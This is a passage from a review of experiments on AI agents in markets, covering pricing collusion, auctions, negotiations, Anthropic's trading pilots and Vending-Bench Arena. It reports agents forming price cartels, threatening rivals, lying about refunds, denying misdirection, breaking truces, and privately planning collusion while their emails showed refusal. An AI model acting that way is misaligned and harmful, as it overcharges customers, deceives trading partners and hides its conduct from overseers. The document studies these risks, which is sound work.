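| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 1.62 | 10% |
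| **One can't see the other's past prices** | 1.58 | 7% |
| **A larger and a smaller model** | 1.78 | 21% |
| **An LLM and a Q-learning program that keeps learning** | 1.58 | 8% |
| **Three patient agents** | 2.00 | 36% |
| **Four patient agents** | 1.63 | 11% |
| **Five patient agents** | 1.51 | 3% |

The researchers conclude that collusion is fragile, since most differences between sellers weakened it. A difference in model size did not weaken it, but more than doubled the time prices took to settle. With five sellers, or with a Q-learning program in the market, prices never settled.

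The figures for larger markets seem to understate how far prices were above equilibrium, because Keppo and colleagues compare all of them with 1.47, the equilibrium price for two sellers. The equilibrium price falls as sellers join. If the rest of the demand formula stayed the same, it is about 1.33 for four sellers and 1.31 for five, so the agents' prices were about 23% and 15% above equilibrium. Under the same assumption, the monopoly price for three sellers would be exactly 2.00, which is what those agents charged, although they may have chosen it because it is a round number.

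*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies with as little reasoning as each allowed. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers gained 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini sellers 72%, DeepSeek sellers 24% and GPT sellers none. The GPT sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away, so high prices alone are a poor measure of successful collusion. Because these were the cheapest models, the ranking is weak evidence of how the companies' best models would compare.

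Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets would suggest, and markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only markets with one seller running each model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek in the mixed markets because they charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Fish and colleagues also found, on a smaller scale, that the agent that charged less earned more when they paired their two prompts.

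In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost played a Bertrand game, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents that could message each other privately began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on minimum prices. Agents with no direct channel still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Models have also used messages to form cartels in a longer simulation of vending machine businesses.

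The agreement on minimum prices is fairly clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers of identical goods would also match each other to the penny in a fully competitive market. The matching would be stronger evidence if the price was far above the wholesale cost, but Anthropic's short description doesn't include that margin.

Anthropic thinks the agents colluded because copies of a model tend to act alike. Acting alike can keep prices high, but it can also end cooperation all at once. In another Anthropic test, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could communicate, they all betrayed each other at the same moment.

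### What a prompt can change

The evidence is mixed on whether an owner can prevent collusion with the right instructions, even if one sentence about undercutting can lower prices. When Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, the average price fell only from 1.69 to 1.68, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. This is consistent with the theory, because a high price can last at any discount factor above the threshold, and a general preference for early profit need not push an agent below it. Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted agents, which had to ignore the future altogether, did price competitively.

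Keppo and colleagues also told agents based on GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The price charged by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1. Few firms would choose to give this instruction, since a seller makes only 4 cents per unit at that price, compared with 47 cents at the competitive price. The agents seem to have read the instruction as an order to undercut, because avoiding collusion doesn't require charging less than the competitive price. Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents charged equally low prices without the instruction.

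Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban on collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, and only outside enforcement did. Their agents, one type of which also used GPT-5 Mini, chose quantities for two products, as in Lin and colleagues' game. One possible reason for the difference is that a seller in a pricing game can easily see that competing means charging less. It is less obvious that leaving a market where one's costs are higher could count as collusion.

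Prompts can also have the opposite effect. In Yao and colleagues' bidding game, one set of instructions led rivals to lower their bids together. Bidders in auctions can be equally sensitive to wording.

### Whether it is collusion in law

Most of these results are algorithmic collusion under Fish and colleagues' broad definition. The legal definition is narrower and generally requires an agreement. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

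Anthropic's agents with a private channel come closest to a traditional cartel, since they agreed on minimum prices in writing. A court would have to decide whether an agreement between programs counts as one between their owners, who may not have known about it. Lin and colleagues note that regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission consider market division illegal. But the agents in their experiment never agreed on anything, and a real firm can drop a product for its own reasons.

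Intent is also hard to establish. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that cartels formed by self-taught algorithms may be very difficult to prosecute, because firms may not know what strategy their algorithm has learned. A model's own answers can mislead even a careful owner. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it replied that it would not.

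American officials have started to hold firms responsible for what their pricing technology does. In May 2026 Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology, and that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Firms can now expect prosecutors to ask about this, but high prices are still legal if firms haven't agreed to set them.

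Another approach is to restrict the data that pricing programs can use. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, addressed the use of competitors' nonpublic data. Keppo and colleagues see their experiment with hidden prices as support for such measures, and Bichler and colleagues' results are consistent with this view when both sellers use the same design. Such restrictions would be harder to apply in online shops, where anyone can look up a rival's price.

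In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but gained less from it than Claude or DeepSeek. A rule against leading prices upwards would therefore punish Gemini's owner but not the firms that profited more.

### What an audit would have to test

Reading an agent's prompt is not enough to tell whether it will collude, since both of Fish and colleagues' prompts look innocent. The agent's written reasoning may not help either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the reasoning models it tested tended to collude whatever the prompt conveyed about the firm's intentions, and that their written reasoning could not reliably reveal the collusion. It proposes requiring models to pass behavioural tests before they make decisions in real markets.

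Bichler and colleagues report that the same model set near-monopoly prices in some deployments and competitive prices in others. If they are right, certifying the model alone would cover too little. They want regulators to test the whole pricing system, including its memory, the data it receives and how often it sets prices. Five features with two options each would already make 32 versions to test, and the auditor would also have to choose opponents for them.

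A pricing agent that competes fiercely with a copy of itself may still charge high prices against a rival that keeps its price high, as the summary agent did. In that case, no single firm's system explains the market price. Bichler and colleagues therefore recommend that firms record each price, the information the agent had when setting it, and whether a person overruled it. Average prices alone wouldn't show whether prices stayed high or cycled between anchoring and undercutting.

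An auditor with access to the system can also rewind a market and change one thing, which is impossible with human managers. Fish and colleagues did this to change an agent's notes, and an auditor could change a rival's price instead. If a deep price cut leads to a long period of low prices, the threat of punishment is probably helping to keep prices up. If the agent mostly ignores the cut, as Gemini did with smaller ones, its high price is more likely a habit that rivals can exploit.

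## Auctions, bargaining and trading floors

Most of the pricing experiments used a formula in place of customers, so only the sellers could respond to each other. Auctions and negotiations have agents on both sides, and a buyer's agent can resist a price that suits the seller. In the best-known market of this kind, the double auction, many buyers post bids, many sellers post asks, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Most of the world's large financial exchanges work this way.

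### How four traders find a price

Suppose Ann and Ben each want a ticket to the same concert, and Cara and Dan each have one to sell. Each of them knows only their own limit:

| Trader | Limit |
|---|---|
| **Ann (buyer)** | Pays at most 90 dollars |
| **Ben (buyer)** | Pays at most 60 dollars |
| **Cara (seller)** | Accepts at least 40 dollars |
| **Dan (seller)** | Accepts at least 70 dollars |

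If Ann tries to buy Cara's ticket for 50 dollars, Ben can bid 55, and Ann has to raise her bid until Ben drops out at 60. If Cara holds out for 80, Dan can offer a ticket for 75, and Cara has to lower her price until Dan drops out at 70. The price settles between 60 and 70 dollars, where only Ann still wants to buy and only Cara still wants to sell. This is the competitive equilibrium, and the traders can reach it without knowing each other's limits.

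The sale creates 50 dollars of value, the gap between Ann's limit and Cara's, and the price only determines how the two share it. Other trades create less. If Ann bought from Dan for 80 dollars and Ben bought from Cara for 50, each of the four would gain 10 dollars, for a total of 40. Economists measure a market's efficiency by the share of the maximum possible gain that its trades achieve, which is 80% here.

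In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published laboratory experiments in which groups of people traded like this for several rounds. Prices moved close to the equilibrium, although nobody had told the traders what it was.

### LLM traders in Smith's market

AucArena, which Chen and colleagues released in 2023, was one of the first auction tests for LLM agents. It measures how well agents bid, but not whether the goods go to the buyers who value them most. Jia and Yuan (2024) studied that question in a workshop paper, *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, by repeating Smith's experiment with LLM traders. Unlike people, the models did not reach the equilibrium.

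Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tried again with newer models. Their market has 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and the limits on each side run from 0.75 to 3.25 dollars in steps of 25 cents. Six buyers would pay 2 dollars or more and six sellers would accept 2 dollars or less, so the equilibrium is six trades at 2 dollars. Each agent can trade once per round, for five rounds. In each round, a program picks agents at random, up to 300 times, and shows each one its own limit, the best bid and ask so far, and the history of offers. A new offer must improve on the best one from the same side. If it reaches the best offer from the other side, the two agents trade immediately.

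Struski and colleagues ran this market ten times with each of three models. The table gives averages for the first and last rounds, next to Smith's results with people. "Spread of prices" is the typical distance of a price from 2 dollars, as a percentage of 2 dollars.

| Traders | Trades | Average price (dollars) | Spread of prices | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 2.6 → 3.5 | 2.00 → 1.82 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 47% → 67% |
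| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 5.4 → 4.1 | 1.94 → 2.24 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 83% → 72% |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | 5.5 → 6.2 | 2.33 → 2.13 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 79% → 91% |
| **People (1962)** | 5 → 6 | 1.80 → 2.03 | 11.8% → 3.5% | – |

None of the models reached the equilibrium. The smallest model came closest, but its prices still varied as much in the last round as people's prices did in the first. Struski and colleagues warn against concluding that small models make better traders, because they did not design the experiment to compare model sizes.

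The larger GPT-5.4 traded least because its agents improved on the best price by one cent at a time and mostly waited to accept an offer until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. Closing a one-dollar gap this way takes about 100 offers, and a round has only 300 turns, so few trades could happen before the round ended. Gemini agents accepted offers at a wider gap, about 50 cents on average.

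Longer rounds might have produced more trades. Struski and colleagues reply that a slow market misses gains from trade until it settles, and that its prices are less reliable in the meantime. This slowness matters less for software than for people, because an exchange for AI agents could allow many more turns.

More turns would not fix everything, because the agents also made the wrong trades. Five trades between the best-placed buyers and sellers achieve the whole possible gain of 7.50 dollars, since the sixth pair both have a limit of exactly 2 dollars and gain nothing. GPT-5.4 mini averaged more than five trades in every round and still lost 9% to 21% of the gain. Most of that loss must have come from traders like Ben and Dan, who traded when someone better placed should have. GPT-5.4 made too few trades as well as the wrong ones. In its worst round it averaged 2.2 trades and 36% efficiency,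 whereas the two most valuable trades alone would have achieved 60%.

GPT-5.4's agents haggled over cents but were careless with larger sums. Once one side of the market had made an offer, agents on the other side almost always opened at exactly their own limit, which would leave them no profit if accepted. GPT-5.4 mini behaved differently as a buyer and as a seller. Over 90% of its sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, while nearly 40% of its buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents. The market is symmetric, so this difference comes from the model, and it probably helps explain why the model's average price stayed above 2 dollars in every round.

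Besides using newer models than Jia and Yuan's 2024 study, the 2026 study by Struski and colleagues averaged over repeated runs and changed the rules of the exchange. In Jia and Yuan's market, the program recorded the prices agents posted and matched them whenever a bid and an ask crossed, but it did not require each offer to improve on the last. Either the newer models or the new rules could have produced the partial convergence. Running the old models under the new rules would separate their effects.

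Struski and colleagues also raise a problem for research on tacit collusion in posted prices, which often treats prices above the equilibrium as a sign of collusion. This assumes that agents who weren't colluding would reach the equilibrium. If LLM traders miss it even without colluding, a high price is weaker evidence. The warning is sound, but it doesn't apply equally to every experiment. GPT-5.4's average price was at or below 2 dollars in four of the five rounds, so agents that fail to converge don't always price too high. And in Deshpande and Jacobson's market, GPT-4 found the equilibrium against simple programs and restricted production only against a copy of itself.

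### Bidders with a message channel

Collusion is easier to recognise when agents can write to each other. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a series of auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all LLMs. In each of eight rounds, they submitted sealed offers, and the price of each trade was halfway between the matched bid and ask. Each agent was told to maximise its own total profit. Each was also told how to send private messages, but not what to use them for, and was told it could stay silent.

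Sellers used the channel to agree on minimum prices and to take turns at winning. "Let's rotate who gets the high bid", one Grok 4 agent proposed. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then read the records and gave each game a score out of 10 for illegality. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored higher than other models from the same company:

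| Company | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| **xAI** | Grok 4: 75%; Grok 3 Mini: 30% | Grok 3 Beta: 19% |
| **DeepSeek** | R1: 71% | V3: 26% |
| **OpenAI** | o4-mini: 62%; o3: 51% | GPT-4o: 23% |

These models also differ in age and size, so reasoning may not be the cause.

The messages leave little doubt that many sellers tried to fix prices, but the percentages are less reliable. The judge, o3, was also one of the models under test, and it counted some conduct that is hard to call price-fixing. In a version of the auction where agents could not write to others in the same role, a seller run by Claude Opus 4 arranged with a buyer to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. o3 scored this 9 out of 10. The arrangement bypasses the auction and may shut out rivals, but it also resembles ordinary haggling between a buyer and a seller. Comparing prices with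 the messaging channel on and off would measure harm better.

The prompt may have encouraged the agents too. It described each one as an "execution algorithm" and assigned risk checks to another system, so an agent could reasonably infer that obeying the law was someone else's job. As a next step, the post proposes explicitly banning price coordination. Bans have had mixed results with pricing agents, and a written channel would make it easier to see whether agents obey the ban or try to get around it.

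### One buyer and one seller

If Ben and Dan leave the ticket market, Ann and Cara can agree on any price from 40 to 90 dollars. When Ben and Dan were competing with them, that range was only 10 dollars wide. With the wider range, the price depends much more on whose agent bargains better.

In December 2026 Yale University publicised a study of 15,000 negotiations among five AI models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported the study but did not name the models or the winner. The study is almost certainly *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which has the same number of negotiations and models and mostly Yale authors.

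The agents haggled over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings, and each agent had an invented price limit. The seller posted a price, then the two sides took turns sending messages and making formal offers for up to ten rounds. Each of the five models played both roles against every model, including itself, and each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items. For 400 items a deal could benefit both sides. For the other 200 the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the right result was no deal.

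If the buyer's limit is b, the seller's limit is s and they agree on a price p, then

buyer's share = (b − p)/(b − s) and seller's share = (p − s)/(b − s).

At a price of 75 dollars, for example, Ann gets 15 of the 50 dollars, or 30%, and Cara gets 70%. The next table shows each model's average share multiplied by the proportion of possible deals it closed, so a failed negotiation counts as zero.

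| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 21.0% | 54.7% |

The model o3 won in both roles. All five models date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to today's best negotiators, but the reasons for it are still of interest.

Economic theory suggests that tough bargaining should cost some deals. In a model from 1983, the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson let a buyer and a seller each name one price in secret. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade halfway between the two. Let each limit be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars. In the model's best-known equilibrium,

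bid = ⅔b + 8⅓ and ask = ⅔s + 25.

A buyer who would pay 80 dollars then bids about 62, and a seller who would accept 60 asks for 65. They miss a deal worth 20 dollars, but a more generous offer would earn either of them less on average. They trade only when the buyer's limit is at least 25 dollars above the seller's. In the same year Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, when limits are private in this way, no set of trading rules can secure every worthwhile deal without money from outside.

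Yet o3 took the largest share and also closed the most deals, 98.0% of the possible ones as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to its combination of a high first price and large concessions. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its limit on average, versus 1.97 to 2.14 times for the other models, and then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any of them. With a limit of 100 dollars, it would ask for 304, then 192, then 141. A seller that opened at 200 and gave up half its margin each round would ask for 200, 150 and 125, so o3 would still be asking for more despite its larger concessions.

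As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse, giving up 67% of its remaining margin per round, the most of any buyer. Its negotiations were the shortest, but it also closed the smallest share of deals, 86.4%, so conceding quickly didn't help it reach agreement. Bergemann and colleagues see this as a warning against agents that are agreeable by default. But the same model was an average seller, which would be unlikely if training had simply made it too agreeable to bargain well.

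These are correlations between how models bargained and the results they got. Bergemann and colleagues did not, for instance, make GPT-4.1 open at three times its limit to see whether its results improved. Their prompt also advised every agent to open aggressively and make ever smaller concessions, so the ranking may partly reflect how models used this advice.

They interpret o3's selling as price discrimination, in which the seller uses successive offers to discover how much each buyer will pay. As evidence, they note that o3 took 88.4% of the gain when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% when selling to a copy of itself. A simpler possibility is that o3 opened high and came down in the same way every time, which would also get more from weak buyers than from strong ones. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four models with human negotiators, found that people adapted to the situation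 while models started from an extreme position however much bargaining power they had. If that is true of o3, its high opening was more a fixed pattern than a response to the buyer.

In a competition at MIT, people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI agents, which then took part in over 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents got better outcomes. This is compatible with the earlier finding on concessions, because an agent can be warm in tone and still refuse to concede on price.

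The most worrying results come from the 200 items on which no deal made sense. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold about 23 of these items (11.5%) below its own limit, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sold about 19 (9.5%). As a seller, o3 never did so. The instructions explicitly forbade such sales, and each agent had its exact limit, so an owner could not have prevented these losses just by stating the limit clearly.

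People may not do much better than these agents. *PieArena* (2026) compared language models with 167 negotiation sessions at an elite business school and concluded that the leading models negotiate at the level of MBA students.

### A market for employees' belongings

In all of these experiments, a program generated the traders' limits and nobody received the goods. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco offered their own belongings for sale in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had 100 dollars to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting the employees.

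Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus copies counted, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total. Participants learned which copy counted after answering a survey about all four, then met and exchanged the goods.

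The two mixed markets show what a better model is worth, because chance decided who got one:

| Effect of having Opus rather than Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Deals per person** | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| **Price received for the same item** | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| **Price paid for the same item** | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| **Chance that an item sells** | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |

The price estimates also use the all-Opus markets, which help establish what each item is normally worth. The average price across all four markets was about 20 dollars, so the gains are 12% or 13% of a typical sale. Sometimes the gap was much wider. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for 38 dollars, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for 65.

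Much of this advantage depends on other people having a worse agent. If the two price effects simply add up, an item sold between two Opus agents would cost only 23 cents more than one sold between two Haiku agents (2.68 − 2.45 = 0.23). Everyone would have paid for a better model, but prices would hardly change. By contrast, an additional deal makes both owners better off if both want it.

Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to agree for the result to be statistically significant. The fairness ratings are more convincing. Participants also had an advantage over real customers, because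 they could see the results of all four markets, while someone who sends an agent to a real market sees only one.

Tomašev and colleagues had predicted that more capable assistants would get better deals, and the results of Project Deal and the Yale negotiations support that prediction. Judging by Project Deal, people who get worse deals may not complain. A bad service normally loses customers once they realise it is bad, but that protection is weak if people with a poor agent think they were treated fairly.

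Anthropic also looked at whether an owner's instructions made a difference. Some participants wanted a friendly agent and others a tough one, including one who told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Tough instructions had no statistically significant effect on what buyers paid, or on what sellers received once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices. Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions.

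The price data don't fully support this conclusion. Buyers with tough agents paid an estimated 56 cents more, with a p-value of 0.778. That implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so tough instructions could have saved buyers as much as a better model did. Participants also chose their own instructions, and people who ask for a tough agent may differ from others in what they want to buy.

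### What agents knew about their owners

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor, aiming for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. Interests conflict less in a swap than in a sale. Two people may want the same book, but a swap can leave both sides happier without either paying more.

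Each participant also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent understood their preferences. Agents put two books in the same order as their owners 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners. Laboratory experiments can't reveal this problem, because the program gives each agent its exact price limit. In Project Deal, where agents traded real goods, one agent guessed its owner's taste perfectly but bought him a snowboard without knowing he already had the same one. Better negotiating could have lowered the price but wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

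After the live event, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's, because Anthropic varied the instructions itself instead of relying on what participants had asked for.

Prompts can still matter in other settings. In Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment, one extra sentence lowered prices noticeably, and entrants in the MIT competition could change only the prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that its Project Deal result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed. Any comparison between the effects of models and prompts depends on which models and instructions the experimenter picks. Replacing a company's best model with its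 smallest is a big change, while adding a sentence asking for toughness may be a small one.

### Colleagues as customers

The participants in both projects worked for the company that makes Claude, and those in Project Deal had volunteered for the experiment. This matters most when interpreting their opinions of it. In Project Deal, 46% said they would pay for such a service, which is probably a poor estimate of how many members of the public would.

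They were also trading with colleagues. One participant told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Few people worry about this with strangers on the internet. Everyone expected to meet the other side in the office to hand over the goods, which discourages fraud. Anthropic says the market was not especially competitive or adversarial. It expects that businesses may try to catch the attention of AI agents, as they now do with people, or plant text that tricks an agent into acting against its owner.

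The price difference between Opus and Haiku is less open to this objection. Each person was assigned a model at random, so the employees' enthusiasm for Claude can't explain why the same ruby sold for 65 dollars with one model and 35 with the other. The gap could still be larger or smaller elsewhere. Among strangers with more at stake, a weak agent might lose more than a couple of dollars on each item.

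All the agents were Claude models, so neither project shows how agents from different companies would deal with each other. Anthropic sells both Opus and Haiku, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that a better model pays for itself, although it presents the result mainly as a worry about inequality.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a similar effect in retail negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. That gap is much smaller than the one in Project Deal, but an average can hide expensive mistakes. In one negotiation, a buyer hoped to spend 500 dollars on an iPhone that normally cost about 1,000, and the agent bought it for 900. Anthropic's employees had 100 dollars each to spend in Project Deal, so none of them could have overspent by that much on a single purchase.

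## Rival vending machine businesses run for a simulated year

The agents in these auctions and negotiations did little except bargain. An agent that runs a business also has to find suppliers, keep its shelves full, answer complaints and remember agreements it made months earlier. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI models, included all of these tasks in *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which an LLM agent runs one vending machine for a simulated year. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, the agent competes with rivals.

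### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. If it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. The starting money would cover the fee for 250 days, so the greater danger is wasting money on bad stock. The agent looks for wholesalers online, orders from them by email and moves the deliveries from a storeroom to the machine. Its sales depend on prices, the season, the weather and the day of the week, among other things.

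Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, for example by advertising one price and charging another, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries can be late, a reliable supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, more than a model can process at once, so the agent has tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and the agent is told this in its prompt. Unsold stock adds nothing to the score, and a good reputation helps only if it has already brought in money. The headline score is the average of five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, though Andon Labs has used six in its latest tests.

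In the Arena, several agents each run a vending machine at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is judged on its own balance. In terms of money, this is a mixed-motive game, like the one between the kettle shops.

The prompt can make the competition closer to a zero-sum game. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of what Anthropic reported about its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an Arena prompt that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. To avoid shutdown, an agent then has to finish ahead of the others. A cartel that raises every agent's profits equally doesn't help it get ahead, but joining a cartel and then breaking the agreement might.

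### Cartels from February to June

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record for a single vending machine in February 2026, with an average balance of $8,017.59. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the previous best as $5,478.16, by Gemini 3.

In the Arena, Opus 4.6 cooperated with its rivals on prices, at customers' expense, but competed with them on nearly everything else. It recruited all three into a price cartel, and when the price of bottled water rose to $3, it congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination". According to Futurism, it also sent the other members to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. When the machine run by ChatGPT was short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 sold it some at a 75% markup, according to Gay Pages' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026).

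Andon Labs saw similar conduct in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, including lies about refunds and attempts to control a rival's prices by controlling its supplies. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, which came out in May, still fixed prices, though less often, and that the company found no instance of the other misconduct.

When Opus 4.8 did join a cartel, it colluded thoroughly. In one run, it raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34% and noted a few steps later that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened agents that charged less than the agreed price. It warned one that Opus 4.8 and another cartel member had much larger reserves and would outlast it in a price war, then politely asked it to restore its prices.

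Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Opus models. Giving up cartels can't have been the reason, because it also did badly when it ran a machine alone and had nobody to collude with. Andon Labs found more ordinary reasons. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and it often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, it priced Coke far above its competitors and wrote about "premium positioning" while its sales stopped.

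At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 also reasoned too much, using about five times as many reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model works in) as Opus 4.7. The program therefore had to condense the accumulated text more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot things as a result. Opus 4.8 did better at a lower setting, but still not as well as Opus 4.7.

Of Opus 4.8's weaknesses, only its poor bargaining could be connected with honesty. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted, and inventing rival offers gives an agent an extra bargaining tool. It is unclear how much of the difference came from lying and how much from skill.

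Claude Fable 5 returned to the earlier behavior in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished last, even though it also planned to make a rival dependent on it as a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

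Five games are too few for a firm conclusion, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in a separate internal business simulation. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference could still be due to chance. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least that large would appear about 10% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

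In one run, Fable 5 identified price fixing as illegal and unethical, "even in a simulation", and ruled it out, but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes another case, in which the model's emails showed only a refusal to join a cartel while it privately planned to match its rivals' higher prices. The plan moved the model from explicit collusion towards tacit collusion, which is generally legal.

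### The price floor in July

In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew that their rivals were AI models, but not which model ran which machine, because they went by human names.

All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

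Suppose that 30 customers a day buy a bottle from the cheapest machine and split evenly if prices are equal:

| Prices | Sol's profit | Opus 5's profit | Kimi K3's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All charge $2.15** | $6.50 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| **Sol charges $2.14** | $19.20 | $0 | $0 |
| **Sol and Opus 5 charge $2.14** | $9.60 | $9.60 | $0 |

By giving up one cent per bottle, Sol could nearly triple its profit for as long as the others kept their word. In the actual game, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how Opus 5 then accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report Sol, since undercutting was competition and not fraud. Opus 5 then matched the price of $2.14. Sol complained to the management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

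TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, over all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each agent made, because an agent that makes more truces has more to break. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. It once recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later made similar proposals, such as dividing up the products.

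Breaking a price truce is also an odd kind of misconduct. It shows that an agent can't be relied on to keep its promises, which matters to anyone who trades with it, but it also lowers prices for the customers the agents had agreed to overcharge. A test that penalized both forming cartels and breaking them would count Sol's cut to $2.14 as a second offence, even though the cut undid a little of the harm of the first.

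### Two scores for Opus 5

Some news reports gave the wrong winner for July. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the contest and then says that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as the model's average from running a machine alone. In the Arena contest, Opus 5 came second to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures in TechFeed.

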